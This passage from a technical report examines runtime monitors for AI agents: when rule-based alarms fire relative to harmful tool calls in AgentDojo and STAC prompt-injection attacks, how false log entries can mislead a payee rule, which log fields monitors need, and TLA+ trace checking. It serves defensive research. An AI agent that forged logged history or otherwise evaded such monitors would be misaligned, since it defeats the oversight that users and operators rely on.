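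### Alarms before the harmful step

An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes early enough.

| Alarms in the run | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC chains |
|---|---|---|
| At least one before the harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
| Only at the harmful call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| None | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

Early AgentDojo alarms had a median lead of one tool call. A monitor that reads each call before the tool executes it, as the live systems do, could also have stopped the attacks in the middle row.

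The 52.4% probably overstates how often the rules detected an attack in progress. The rules respond to the kind of action, so an early alarm may come from the ordinary part of the user's task. In banking, four out of five benign runs raise an alarm. To isolate the alarms caused by attacks, one would have to compare each attacked run with an attack-free run of the same task and count only the additional alarms. In STAC, every step before the last is harmless by design, so few alarms come early.

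### Trusting the recorded history

The payee rule depends on the log's history. False entries in a log can cause any rule that relies on it to give a wrong verdict, even if hashes protect the log.

As a remedy, Kekatos and colleagues tested trusting only answers to lookups that the agent itself made. A payee p counts as known if the agent issued a lookup earlier in the run and the answer contained p. It isn't enough for p to appear in something that looks like a tool result. The log therefore has to record which answer belongs to which call. In Wang and colleagues' provenance graph, a checker can find the call by following the "generate" edge back from the answer.

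With this change, none of the false entries in the test misled the rule any longer. The payee rule still caught 403 of 576 attacks and flagged 6 of 25 benign runs, and the email rule's results also stayed the same. The team states that the remedy fails against an attacker who can fake a matching lookup or who controls the tool that answers it. The evidence covers only the kinds of false entry that the team tried.

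The original rule and the stricter one gave identical results on logs without false entries, so an organisation that tests its rules only on such logs can't tell which of the two it has.

The team proposes three further conditions, which it couldn't test because the benchmarks lack the necessary fields. A trusted contact should have been in the directory before the session began, an approval should name the exact payee and amount, and a payment to a new payee should require an explicit confirmation.

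### Twelve fields for a log

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. The table lists these fields and adds what each would contribute to an evidence node, using the deletion rule and variant B as the example.

| Field | Does the evidence node need it? |
|---|---|
| tool | Yes, to recompute the label "delete" |
| action | Yes, for the same reason |
| object | Yes, to tell record 17 from record 12 |
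| session_id | Yes, to identify the run |
| source | Yes, to show where the approval came from |
| trust_domain | Yes, to show whether that source is one the rule accepts |
| actor | If several agents are at work, or if the agent could approve its own request |
| approval_id | If each approval covers only one deletion |
| timestamp | If the rule has a limit in clock time (otherwise the order is enough) |
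| recipient | For payments and messages |
| state_before | For rules about the state of the data, such as whether a backup existed |
| state_after | For the same rules, to show what the action changed |

The three benchmarks record the tool and the action, but they name the object in only about a third to a half of the runs. The recipient appears in 58.4% of STAC chains and 5.8% of R-Judge records. All three benchmarks lack real timestamps, approval and session identifiers, the two states and the trust domain, so the evidence node for variant B could not be built from any of these logs, even one that contained exactly that sequence of events.

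An evidence node also needs some items that are not among the twelve. The monitor can supply the rule, the version of the labelling script and the hashes, but only the logging system can supply the sequence numbers that support the completeness claim. The payee remedy also needs an identifier that links each answer to its lookup, unless "source" already provides that link.

According to Kekatos and colleagues, recording the fields adds little overhead because the software that runs the agent has all of them when it calls a tool. This is plausible for most of the fields, but the state before and after an action may be an exception if the data is in an outside database, because reading it could take two more queries per call. Kekatos and colleagues also point out that a field for approvals stays empty if nobody is there to give them. They would most like to see a benchmark that combines τ-bench's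 conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

### Checks on production systems

Companies already compare logs from conventional software with temporal specifications. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog built such a tool, FETCh, which continuously checks the behaviour of production systems against TLA+ specifications and found a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. TLA+ is a language for describing systems as sequences of states. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) explains that its "always" and "eventually" operators work like G and F.

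This is a company's account of its own software, and one bug doesn't show how many faults such checks find or how many false alarms they raise. The reason for trying them is still sound. Two years earlier, Datadog's *How We Use Formal Modeling, Lightweight Simulations, and Chaos Testing* had pointed out that a model can validate a system's design but not its implementation.

In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024), Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues have a program log changes to the variables in its specification. A model checker then searches for a run that the specification allows and that matches the log. If the log omits some variables, the checker looks for values that would fit. The researchers found discrepancies in every program they tried.

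A discrepancy can also mean that the specification is wrong. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes this for two widely used programs that keep copies of data consistent across servers. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote TLA+ models from the programs' code. Antithesis, which sells testing software, then compared the models with test runs and corrected the code or the model until every run matched.

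The method also applies to the parts of an agent system that are ordinary code. A developer could specify the approval service and the deletion tool in TLA+, allow the language model to request any deletion at any time, and require that the tool carry out only approved ones. Continuously checking production logs against this specification would then reveal an unapproved deletion, even in a run that no test had anticipated. The check would not assess the model's requests, because the specification permits all of them.

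Labelling is harder for an agent than for a conventional program. A conventional program can log its own variables exactly, although MongoDB (2025) describes how difficult it is to match them to a specification's variables when the program runs on several machines. If an agent receives approvals by email, no variable in its code holds the set of approved records, so someone would first have to build a labeller to produce that set.
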